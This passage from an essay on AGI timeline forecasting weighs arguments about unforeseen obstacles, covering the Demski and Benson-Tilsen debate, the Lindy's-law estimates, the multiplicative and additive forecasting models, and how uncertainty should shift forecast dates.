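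The next premise is that computer hardware does not contain these ideas by default, just as "piles of steel aren't randomly bridges". Benson-Tilsen infers that, before one looks at the evidence, AGI is probably a long way off. Demski accepts the premise but rejects the inference, arguing that the same reasoning would have put bridges a long way off, even though people who want to cross a river can build a simple one fairly easily. A commenter replied that bridges were a long way off for most of the time before the first one was built. Benson-Tilsen added that even a capable builder with a stack of steel has to understand loads.

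The analogy shows that somebody must have the right ideas, but not that those ideas take long to find. Anyone can lay a log across a stream, but long suspension bridges became possible only after centuries of engineering. We can't tell which of these AGI resembles without knowing how much understanding is still missing.

The argument now depends mostly on the remaining premise, that there is no strong evidence that people already have most of the necessary ideas. In 2025 Benson-Tilsen pointed out that language models did badly on truly new problems, needed far more data than a person, and did much less with their knowledge than a human could have done with the same knowledge. On this view, people who are impressed by a model's conversation should conclude both that the model is more intelligent than they expected a machine to be and that conversation requires less general intelligence than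 they had thought. Benson-Tilsen concludes from these premises that forecasters know little and should spread their timelines widely, an inference that needs separate examination.

Demski agreed about the weaknesses but doubted that they were fundamental. Researchers in the BabyLM competition had trained models on roughly as much language as a person learns from, and the models reached the level of GPT-2, which dates from 2019. Demski took this as a sign that companies just hadn't needed to use less data. Benson-Tilsen replied that GPT-2 was much worse than current models. They also disagreed about an experiment in which models that had seen only the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could sometimes write out its code. Demski saw a little creativity in this, but Benson-Tilsen thought the models were attaching a label to a concept they already had.

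Demski objected that this was a "god-of-the-gaps" argument, a term for crediting God with whatever science cannot yet explain. "Creativity" is vague enough that a critic can keep redefining it as whatever AI has not done yet, so that no achievement narrows the supposed gap. The objection is strong against anyone who defines the gap only after seeing what AI has achieved. Benson-Tilsen partly avoided this by listing in advance what language models would probably not do.

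### Whether researchers can simply keep trying

Mateusz Bagiński, who attended a live debate between Demski and Benson-Tilsen, made a more general case for hidden obstacles. People who worry about AI safety often compare fixing dangers one by one to playing whack-a-mole, because new dangers keep appearing. On this view, even an optimist who has an answer to each known danger should expect one that nobody has thought of. Bagiński argued that the same applies to progress in AI. Demski could suggest a way around each shortcoming that Benson-Tilsen named, but he should still expect others that nobody had named.

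Demski replied that the first serious miss in AI safety could be fatal, while a researcher whose attempt to improve a model fails can try again. AI also does not have to overcome every weakness before it matters. If it becomes good enough at programming and research, it can help find and remove the rest.

Researchers who can retry without limit will probably succeed eventually, but each attempt takes time. Demski counts two large changes in how companies train language models: the human feedback behind ChatGPT in 2022 and the training of reasoning models in 2024. At one such change every two years, five more obstacles of that size would take ten years if researchers dealt with them one at a time. If help from AI made each interval a quarter shorter than the last, the five would take about six years, and even an endless series would take no more than eight. Benson-Tilsen doubts that AI will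 much more than double the speed of the research that matters, because the missing ideas are of a kind that most researchers never have. At double speed, five obstacles would take five years and 20 would take 20 years.

Bagiński later made the argument more precise by suggesting that the visible shortcomings may share an underlying cause, a "latent generator" that keeps producing new ones however many researchers patch. Retries would then succeed only with unlimited time, whereas Demski's claim was about 2030. Demski answered that researchers can find the cause by looking for patterns in the shortcomings, and that they get faster as AI improves. A deep cause that nobody has identified could therefore still delay AI research, but researchers can work on it without first proving that it exists.

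### A source of progress that may be running out

Demski compared AI progress to water rising behind a dam. The level had grown exponentially from less than an inch to several feet, so it seemed reasonable to worry that the water would soon come over the top. Benson-Tilsen agreed that this was alarming, but added that the water had risen recently because someone had opened another dam upstream. The upstream water represented the vast store of human writing that had been distilled into models, and that dam was now fully open. If so, the past rate of progress would be a poor guide to the future, because nobody can repeat what caused it.

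This is a better objection to extending the curve than a general expectation of trouble, because it identifies a cause and gives a reason that cause will stop. Demski conceded that a model trained only to imitate people would stall at about the human level, but argued that later methods raise this limit. Human feedback raises it to the quality that people can recognise, even if they could not produce it. Training on problems with checkable answers raises it to whatever developers can test. He also expected AI to combine the field's scattered ideas and quickly put them into code, which would produce a second surge of progress.

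METR's time horizons have kept growing since then, but this would not necessarily surprise Benson-Tilsen. In another of his comparisons, carriages went from one horse to two, four and eight, but nobody ever moved a skyscraper by adding horses. Vehicles became more powerful because people invented other technologies. He likewise expects AI to keep improving, but through ideas that are not yet part of it. A rising curve fits this view, so it is hard to test the view with a general measure of progress. The two sides then differ mainly over how long the new ideas will take.

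### How soon a new paradigm could arrive

In the 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander supposes, for the sake of argument, that language models will never become AGI and that a "new paradigm" is necessary. He then uses Lindy's law to estimate the wait for one. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was nine years old when he wrote, so the median wait for an advance of that size is nine more years. Modern deep learning was 16 years old, so the median wait for an advance of that size is 16 more years. The law also gives a 25% chance that the advance will come within a third of the time already elapsed, which is three years for one like the transformer and a little over five for one like deep learning.

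| Size of the advance | Years since the last one | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer | 9 | 2029 | 2035 | 2053 |
| Deep learning | 16 | 2031 | 2042 | 2074 |

Alexander concludes that the need for a new paradigm doesn't justify treating AGI as remote. This seems right, if incomplete. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* reaches a similar rate by a different method. It guesses that breakthroughs large enough to break the trend in AI's ability to automate software engineering happen about once every ten years. At a constant rate, the chance of one within three years is about 26%.

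Alexander does not mention that the same rule also gives a 25% chance that nothing as important as the transformer will appear before 2053 (last column). He calls Lindy's law "a useful upper bound" on the wait, but the rule has such a long tail that it does not exclude a very long wait.

Alexander treats it as an upper bound because he expects the number of researchers to grow fast enough to make up for the loss of easy discoveries. He says these effects roughly cancel in most fields, so the time between advances stays about constant. In that case Lindy's law is the wrong rule, since it makes a breakthrough less likely with every year that passes without one. In 2009, 42 years after the multi-layer perceptron, it would have given a 2% chance of an equally important advance within a year, but he dates deep learning to 2010. The gaps between landmarks on his list are not constant either, ranging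 from 43 years before deep learning to two years before reasoning models, although a list made in 2026 may well overstate the importance of recent advances.

Alexander also assumes that one advance is enough, while Benson-Tilsen thinks AGI needs several. If AGI needs two separate advances as large as the transformer, and each independently has a 25% chance of arriving within three years, the chance of getting both in that time is only about 6%. It takes nine years for the chance of getting both to reach 25%, and about 15 years if three advances are needed. These figures are probably too pessimistic because one advance may make another easier, but the number of missing advances affects the result more than anything else in the calculation. Even an advance as large as the transformer might not be one that AGI needs.

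A further delay could come between invention and use. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, but Astral Codex Ten attributes most of that gap to building up computing power, which companies now have. The latest example supports this explanation, since coding agents became popular only 15 months after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. But reasoning was an addition to existing language models, and a design that replaced them might need different chips, data and software. If turning such a design into a usable system took two years, the dates for a 25% chance would move to 2031 and 2033.

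### Benson-Tilsen's list and the proofs of 2026

In the 2025 dialogue Benson-Tilsen listed three things that language models would probably not do in the next few years:

- come up, on their own, with many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians;
- do insightful science on their own;
- match the performance of current models with 300 times less training data. (He later thought he should perhaps have said 1,000 or 3,000 times.)

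Mathematical results from autumn 2026 cast doubt on the first two. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Because that was a collaboration, it does not quite meet the condition "on their own". A result from 2 December comes closer. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that an internal Anthropic model found the argument that settled the problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. In October OpenAI had posted a model's solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. Mowshowitz's *New Math from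 OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model had mostly received a single prompt for each.

If mathematics counts as science, the prediction about insightful science has failed. The prediction about concepts is harder to judge. A commenter asked Benson-Tilsen whether AI solutions to some of Paul Erdős's open problems had changed his mind, and he answered "Very little". He said that proving something new is a much broader category than inventing a concept that mathematicians find interesting. He would be surprised and alarmed if mathematicians began building further theory on concepts from the models' reasoning. His list already included this distinction, so he did not invent it to escape the evidence. It should become clear over the next few years whether mathematicians will use the ideas in the new proofs this way. The proofs are not evidence about how much training data a model needs.

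A weakness that both men acknowledged in 2025 has shrunk much faster. Demski had found that models asked to prove a new theorem typically gave a plausible argument with a basic logical error, and that newer models only made the error harder to spot. About 16 months later, models were proving famous conjectures, and computers had checked the proofs line by line.

The evidence on practical competence is more mixed. One commenter on the dialogue thought the strongest argument against short timelines was that AI could not carry out plans in the world, and cited Claude's failure to run a vending-machine business. He said that horizons above 8 to 16 hours on realistic software tasks would change his mind. METR's horizon has passed that mark, although horizons on AI companies' internal work appear to be much shorter. AI still has difficulty running a business, as the café in Stockholm showed.

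### Anthropic's date for "powerful AI"

Anthropic made the most prominent prediction on the other side. In March 2025 it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities at least equal to those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In late 2025 Redwood Research published a post that made this prediction testable. Under its criteria, powerful AI should be able to automate AI research almost completely, along with remote scientific work in most fields and the vast majority of remote office jobs. The prediction fails if AI obviously can't do these things at the start of July 2027. The post gave the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true.

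It also set out the progress needed along the way. Inside an AI company, AI would usually complete engineering tasks that take a person a day by March 2026, two weeks by June, and many months by September. In December, AI would automate research engineering almost entirely.

Progress has been slower than that. In November, Claude was leading only about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work. Redwood Research guessed that horizons on a company's internal tasks are about half of METR's, so a METR horizon of 40 hours would correspond to internal tasks of two and a half working days, which the schedule would have reached in about April. Mathematics is where AI has come closest to the description of a Nobel-level researcher, but AI still does poorly at work that calls for judgment and is far from doing most office jobs. Anthropic's date has not passed, but it is very likely too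 early.

Redwood Research's more cautious forecast, by contrast, was too low. It extended METR's trend to a horizon of 16 hours at the end of 2026, but the November figure was about two and a half times that.

Anthropic never gave a probability for its expectation. If it meant 50%, as Redwood Research supposes, a miss would favour the 6% forecast over Anthropic's by less than two to one. A miss would be even weaker evidence for hidden obstacles, because when Anthropic made the prediction, people had already named the main shortcomings that now keep AI from matching Anthropic's description, such as poor judgment and the inability to learn on the job.

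## Putting a number on obstacles nobody has named

A forecaster who expects hidden obstacles still has to decide how much to allow for them. The structure of an explicit model partly determines this allowance before anyone enters any data. Some models multiply the probabilities of the steps that AGI requires, so each extra step lowers the estimated probability of AGI. Others add up the delays between today's AI and a target, so each extra delay moves the estimated date later but never makes the target unreachable.

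### Multiplying the steps

The best-known model that multiplies the probabilities of successive steps is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest. Each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded, and the result is 0.4%. The contest's judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set a demanding target, which required AI to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour, and companies to be using it at scale.

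| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Chip and power production grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
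| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The table's first two rows include unforeseen research problems, though no row is specifically for obstacles that nobody has named. The explanation of each of these two rows begins "Hard to say". Together they imply a 76% chance that some research problem, named or not, will still be an obstacle in 2043.

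The lowest figure, 16%, rests on a comparison with the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second and that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient. They expected chips to improve at most about 100-fold in 15 years. They gave an 80% chance that AGI would need between 10,000 times less and 10,000 times more computation than a brain.

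AI was soon much cheaper on some work than this comparison suggests. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated that AI was about 30 times cheaper than people on the median task in METR's collection. This shows that the brain is a poor guide to the cost of particular tasks, but not that AI could do all work for $25 an hour, because the tasks in the collection took people hours at most.

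### Steps that succeed or fail together

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Suppose AGI needs ten steps and each has an 80% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If one underlying cause makes them all succeed or all fail, the chance is 80%, even though the steps and their individual probabilities are the same.

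Conditional probabilities are supposed to account for this, but they are hard to estimate. Suppose the algorithms have a 60% chance of arriving by 2043 and, if they do, are equally likely to arrive early or late. If they arrive early, each of four later steps has a 90% chance of being finished in time. If they arrive late, each has a 30% chance. The average for each later step is 60%, and someone who multiplies five figures of 60% gets 7.8%. The right answer is 19.9%, because each later step that succeeds makes it more likely that the algorithms came early. The figures for the four later steps should therefore be 60%, 75%, 84% and 88%.

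A critic made a similar objection in the discussion of the essay. The sum of five uncertain quantities has a 50% chance of being above average, but requiring each of the five to be above average would put the chance at about 3%. That requirement is too strict because a high value for one quantity can make up for a low value for another. Very efficient algorithms could likewise make up for expensive chips.

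Sanders replied that the essay multiplies conditional probabilities, some of which would be much lower without the condition. For instance, a world close to AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's world does. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also thought AGI would make war and heavy regulation more likely, because countries without it would feel threatened and workers would fear for their jobs. If they are right, treating those steps as independent would make the final probability too high.

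But Sanders also agreed that the learning step is "heavily entangled" with the date of the algorithms. The learning step would hardly matter if the algorithms already existed, but algorithms invented in 2038 would leave only about four years for training. A single figure of 40% has to average over all these cases, and the estimates for later steps have to account for which cases remain. The essay states the right rule, but its figures do not show whether the rule was fully applied.

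A longer list of steps can also make the combined estimate too low. A forecaster who divides an 80% step into two independent parts should give each part about 89%. If each part gets 80% because that still seems cautious, the combined chance falls to 64%, although nothing about the world has changed. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall, and Trump won the nomination.

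Listing routes instead of steps raises the estimate. If there are ten independent routes to AGI, each with a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they kept their steps general enough to cover different routes, and that their only firm technical assumption is that AGI will run on ordinary transistors made in expensive factories. This reply works better for algorithms than for robots, because an AI that did all cognitive work without robots would meet the usual definition of AGI but not theirs.

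The essay is therefore more useful as a list of requirements than as a source for the figure of 0.4%. If all ten steps were equally likely, each would need a probability of 79% for the total to reach 10%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders take the difficulty of reaching 10% as a sign that their conclusion is robust, but that difficulty comes mostly from multiplying ten numbers.

### Adding up the delays

*Timelines Forecast*, published alongside the scenario *AI 2027*, uses two models to forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI able to do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. One model starts from the date when AI reaches roughly the level of the best human on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, and adds time for seven gaps between those tasks and the real job. Eli Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and professional forecasters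 from the company FutureSearch each estimated the gaps. The table gives their medians, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| More complex code | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialised skills | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
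| Unknown unknowns | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Unknown unknowns make up roughly 13% of Lifland's total, 9% of Jurkovic's and 20% of FutureSearch's (medians do not add exactly). Lifland's 80% range for them is 1 to 30 months. A distribution with that range and shape has a mean of about 13 months, more than twice its median.

The allowance for unknown unknowns delays the date less than the row suggests, because the model assumes that AI will increasingly speed up AI research as the gaps close. By a rough calculation from Lifland's median values, this speedup halves the time needed to cross the gaps, so the allowance delays the superhuman coder by only about three months. The model in effect assumes that AI will help as much with an unnamed problem as with the named ones, but a problem might stay hidden because it is unlike the problems AI is good at.

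Lifland and Jurkovic explain the other gaps at length but give no argument for the size of the gap for unforeseen obstacles. FutureSearch gives reasons, but they repeat its reasons for the feedback gap word for word, which may be a copying error. A better explanation would be hard to write, though, because anyone who could describe the missing obstacle would have listed it separately.

The model also draws the sizes of the gaps with a correlation of 0.7, so if one is large, the others probably will be too. Such a correlation can make success much more likely in a model that multiplies probabilities, but in one that adds gaps together, it leaves the average total unchanged and makes both very short and very long totals more common. Gaps can't be negative in the model, so an unnamed discovery can shorten the route only through the general speed-up.

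One early critic objected that people have repeatedly closed the gaps they had listed and then found more. The list also omitted the ability to come up with new ideas, which the critic considered the most widely discussed gap. Lifland doubted that a superhuman coder needs much of that ability, but agreed that history gives reason for caution, since people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well.

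The forecast assumes no large catastrophe, no deliberate slowdown and no serious disruption of supplies. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of avoiding all of roughly the same events at 38%. Those events are not the main reason the two forecasts differ, because the multiplying model would still give only 1.1% even if it assumed none of them would happen.

### The shape of the curve

The other model in *Timelines Forecast* extends METR's time horizon, and it has no row for unknown unknowns. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would have to complete real projects that take people about six months. He raised the requirement to ten years of work on METR's kind of task, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. He meant the increase to cover the differences between METR's tasks and real work, many of which nobody had measured.

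The delay added by the higher requirement depends on the curve. Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling of the horizon would take as long as the last, a 45% chance that each would take 10% less time than the last, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more. The table applies these curves to his central figures, a horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and a first doubling time of 4.5 months. It leaves out the model's other adjustments, including the speed-up from AI research.

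| Required horizon | Doublings take 10% less time each | Doublings take equal time | Doublings take 10% more time each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | November 2027 | September 2029 | early 2033 |
| 10 years | April 2028 | spring 2031 | early 2039 |
| 1,200 years | August 2028 | late 2033 | 2055 |

Raising the requirement from six months to ten years adds five months on the fastest curve, 19 months on the middle one and six years on the slowest. On the fastest curve, no requirement, however high, could move the date beyond December 2028, because the doubling times shrink so quickly that they add up to only 45 months, by which time the horizon is infinite. Choosing this curve therefore assumes that hidden difficulties of this kind can add a few months at most.

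In June 2025, the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a long critique of both models that focused on this curve. Titotal argued that the curve fitted METR's past data poorly and gave nearly the same date whatever the starting horizon. The calculation above confirms the second point. If AI's horizon in March 2025 had been 15 seconds instead of 15 minutes, the curve would have reached ten years only about four months later than it does. Lifland argues in defence that the probability of such a curve should depend on the starting horizon, since the arguments for accelerating growth are stronger at long horizons. In a May 2025 update, he had therefore let the chance of acceleration rise with the horizon instead of fixing it at the start.

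Titotal also complained that the models presented personal judgment as technical modelling. A reader who sees code, simulations and probability curves may not notice that the most important inputs are guesses. Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal for finding several mistakes, paid a $500 bounty and promised to fix most of them. They denied that the critique overturned their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgment and that this is unavoidable because there "isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively".

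Even a forecaster who refuses to use judgment has to pick a curve, and METR's data do not show which one is right. Judgment is therefore a legitimate part of the forecast, but the simulations can't make it more reliable. Lifland's 45% chance of accelerating growth needs as much scrutiny as the data, and most readers of the scenario will never have seen his estimate.

The same choice strongly affects the group's next model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in that model and uses eight in its own. It warns that changing only the parameter for whether doublings get easier could move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049.

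### Adjustments from outside the model

That next model, the AI Futures Model of December 2025, extends the time-horizon trend while allowing for changes in computing power, the number of researchers and the help they get from AI. Its main early milestone is the Automated Coder, reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A later milestone, TED-AI, is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to the usual meaning of AGI.

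The new model's forecast for full automation of coding is roughly three to five years later than the old one's. AI Futures Project attributes the change mostly to better modelling and less to new evidence. In the comparison that gives a five-year difference, about two years come from assuming less help from AI before coding is fully automated. Slower growth in computing power and staff, a limit on computing power for experiments, and revised parameters each add about a year. The forecasters had left some of these factors out of the earlier model or treated them too crudely, and none was an obstacle that researchers had just run into.

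The project's forecasters adjust their model's output for whatever they think it omits, and these adjustments contain most of their allowance for the unknown.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Model's output | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | December 2028 | 2030 |
| Jurkovic, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2027 | 2028 |
| FutureSearch, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2032 | 2033 |
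| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2030 | mid-2032 |
| Brendan Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder by January 2030 | 70% | 60% |

The adjustments also cover some factors that people can name, which in April 2025 included politics and the economy. In December, Lifland added a year and a half, mainly for a possible shortage of training data and "unknown model limitations and mistakes." The adjustment moved his 90th percentile much further, from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo kept his median the same and widened his distribution on both sides, with a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050.

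Lifland is glad he distrusted the first model, and he was right to. In May 2025, corrections moved its median from December 2028 to March 2030, close to his adjusted date. The team later found a coding error that had made the median about nine months too early. These errors support leaving room for the unknown, but they were mistakes in the model, so they aren't evidence that AI research is about to meet a hidden obstacle. Lifland makes the same distinction when he says the new model needs a smaller allowance because people have tested it more thoroughly.

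In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), he puts the Automated Coder about a year and a half later than the model does, but TED-AI about a year and a half earlier. The model leaves out AI's effects on hardware design and production and on the wider economy, which he expects to speed up the later stages. He still expects unnamed factors to delay those stages, but he thinks the omitted effects outweigh that delay.

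AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both men's medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo (2026) attributes the change to METR's revised tasks, the results of new models and shorter estimates of the doubling time. He also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady doubling time of four months, that cut moves the forecast about six months earlier.

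The latest update, in August, made the forecasts slightly earlier again and changed how the model sets the date. AI Futures Project now gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, meaning that AI added 100% to engineers' speed. He expected this added speed to double every five months and the Automated Coder to arrive at an uplift of about 20. That requires 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives the spring of 2028. He also treated 1.04 as something like a lower bound for the current uplift. Starting from that value would add almost two years, so uncertainty about the current uplift can affect the forecast more than the usual allowance for unnamed obstacles.

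Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because dates based on uplift, company revenue and METR's horizons came out close together. This agreement helps guard against the risk that one of the measures is misleading. It helps much less against an unforeseen obstacle to AI research, which would make all the dates wrong, because each comes from extending a trend and they rely on the same assumptions about computing power and automated research.

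Halstead thought the model too confident. In his first published forecast, he cut its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, and its chance of nearly 90% by January 2035 to 80%, partly to account for "unknown unknowns". He also allowed for later bottlenecks that an idealised model might miss by making progress from the Automated Coder to TED-AI take at least six months in a quarter of the simulations.

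These forecasts all assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they don't account for governments or companies choosing to slow down. Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was November 2028, according to a reader comment at AI Futures Project that quoted the model's website in August. Lifland's dates are later. AI Futures Project quotes his guess that the biggest cause of their differences over the Automated Coder is "a pure vibes-level difference" about where progress in coding agents is heading.

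### A hypothesis with no content

Philosophers call the possibility that none of the listed hypotheses is true the catch-all hypothesis. It leaves open how likely an unlisted obstacle is and how serious it would be, as Halstead's adjustment for "unknown unknowns" shows. His figures fit a chance of about one in eight that a very serious obstacle blocks the Automated Coder until after 2035. They fit equally well with an even chance that a milder obstacle lowers the probability of the Automated Coder arriving to 50% by 2030 and 70% by 2035.

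The difficulty gets worse when new evidence arrives. To update a hypothesis by Bayes's theorem, one has to know how probable it made the evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to an unlisted obstacle that will hold up AGI for decades. The listed possibilities share the other 80% and make another year of rapid progress 90% likely. If that year then happens, the new probability of the catch-all depends on how likely it had made such a year:

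| Chance of a rapid year under the catch-all | Probability of the catch-all afterwards |
|---|---|
| 90% | 20% |
| 45% | 11% |
| 10% | 3% |

Nobody can calculate the number in the left-hand column, because an obstacle nobody has described might already be slowing AI down, or might have no effect until the last step before AGI. People who expect AGI late can therefore keep their allowance for such obstacles after any number of years of good progress, and people who expect it soon can drop theirs after one, without either group making an arithmetic mistake.

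The philosopher Wesley Salmon suggested comparing only the specific hypotheses with each other, because the catch-all drops out when the probability of one is divided by that of another. This would let a forecaster say that the past year favoured Kokotajlo's model over Lifland's by some ratio. It would not give a median date for AGI, because that requires probabilities that add up to one, including a probability for the catch-all.

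History gives some reason to make that share large. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory without thinking of alternatives that fitted their evidence equally well and that later scientists adopted. Charles Darwin, for example, assumed in his theory of inheritance that a parent's body must produce the material that shapes its offspring. He did not seriously consider that parent and offspring might resemble each other because both had developed from the same inherited material. Stanford concludes that scientists can't reliably establish a fundamental theory by ruling out every rival they can think of when there are probably rivals nobody has thought of.

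Critics reply that science now has far more people and better methods for finding alternatives than it had in Darwin's day. Even if Stanford is right, his argument is about fundamental theories, not forecasts like those of AGI. The argument does support Bagiński's warning that answering every known obstacle does not show that AGI is near. But anyone who concludes that AGI must be far off because every known method has a flaw is also relying on an incomplete list. Stanford's history gives no reason to expect an unconceived alternative to be an obstacle rather than a shortcut.

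Stanford thinks scientists can keep using theories as tools for prediction without believing that they are literally true, and he has argued that funding should reward people who look for radical alternatives. For AI forecasts, the equivalent would be to use a model where it has worked, such as for the next few doublings of the time horizon, and to pay people to look for what it leaves out, as Titotal's bounty did on a small scale.

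*Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), by Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, addresses the problem more directly by studying awareness growth, which happens when someone starts to consider a possibility they had not thought of before. The new possibility may be separate from those already considered, or it may divide one of them more finely. Under a popular rule called reverse Bayesianism, the old possibilities should keep their relative probabilities in either case. Steele and Stefánsson reject this as a general rule, because a new possibility can change how likely the old ones are relative to each other.

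Suppose, for example, that a forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive before or after 2040, and then realises that it may need a kind of hardware nobody has designed yet. It is surely reasonable to move some probability towards the later period, but the rule would keep the two periods equally likely because both were already on the list. So no adjustment made in advance can replace thinking about the obstacle once somebody has named it.

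AGI will arrive in some year or never, so a forecaster can list every possible outcome without knowing every obstacle that might affect the date. The forecaster can therefore assign probabilities to those outcomes without describing each obstacle, as long as the probabilities have some other basis.

Steele and Stefánsson think people can use experience to put a number on obstacles they can't name. People can't foresee what a surprise will be, but they learn to recognise situations where surprises are common and can allow for them. An engineer might add more time to the schedule for a new type of bridge than for a standard one, without knowing what will go wrong. The allowance is then a claim about how often and by how much similar forecasts have been wrong, which people can check against a record.

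The forecasters at AI Futures Project have published a record of this kind. Lifland's median forecast for AGI was 2060 in 2021, 2050 in 2022, 2038 in January 2024 and 2031 in April 2025. It rose to 2035 by the end of 2025, then fell to about mid-2033 in the April update. Kokotajlo's median fell from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2030 by late 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. It had risen to December 2030 by January 2026 and has since fallen again. Their largest revisions, of a decade or more, were all towards earlier dates. Since April 2025, their revisions have been between one and four years, some earlier and some later.

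On this record, an allowance of a year and a half is about the size of an ordinary revision, and the case for always using it to make a forecast later is weak. But two people who became known for expecting AGI soon are not a fair sample of forecasters. Their revisions also show only how far each forecast was from the next one, since nobody can measure a forecast's error until AGI arrives.

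## Does knowing less mean expecting AI later?

AGI cannot arrive before today, but it could arrive arbitrarily late. A forecaster who becomes less sure of the timing therefore seems able to move probability only to later years. If so, ignorance alone favours late dates, even without counting past failures or arguing for hidden obstacles. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen ends his case against confident short timelines with this conclusion, writing that "an uninformed stance implies smeared out, aka 'long', timelines".

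The argument works for some forecasts. Suppose someone is nearly certain that AGI is four years away and then loses confidence. The probability spreads to both earlier and later dates, but it can't spread into the past, so any that would fall before the present is folded back into the future. The table shows the result for a bell curve folded in this way.

| Standard deviation | Median wait | Chance within 2 years | Chance of more than 20 years |
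|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.0 years | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 4 years | 4.2 years | 24% | under 0.1% |
| 20 years | 13.8 years | 8% | 33% |

A moderate loss of confidence hardly changes the median, but it raises the estimated probability of AGI within two years about tenfold. The median changes a lot only when the uncertainty is several times larger than the original estimate of the time until AGI.

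A forecaster can also become less certain without moving the median later. They could leave the first half of the probability where it is and stretch the second half further and further into the future, so that the uncertainty grows without limit while the median stays at four years. A forecaster who starts with a late date may have to move it earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. If they became less sure of this, they would have to give more probability to earlier dates.

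### Yudkowsky's reply to Humbali

Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the general argument in an imaginary dialogue, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky 2021). Its main target is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, which used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation AGI would need. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the report gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. A fictional character called Humbali defends this forecast in the dialogue, which gives the median as 2050. Yudkowsky says that Open Philanthropy does not argue as Humbali does.

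Humbali notices that Yudkowsky seems to expect AGI well before 2050. He infers that Yudkowsky assigns more probability to each of the years before then, which gives his forecast a lower entropy (a measure of how spread out a distribution is). Humbali concludes that, to the extent that Yudkowsky might be wrong, he should move towards maximum entropy and so towards a later date. Before answering, Yudkowsky invites readers to work out whether the possibility of being wrong really has this effect.

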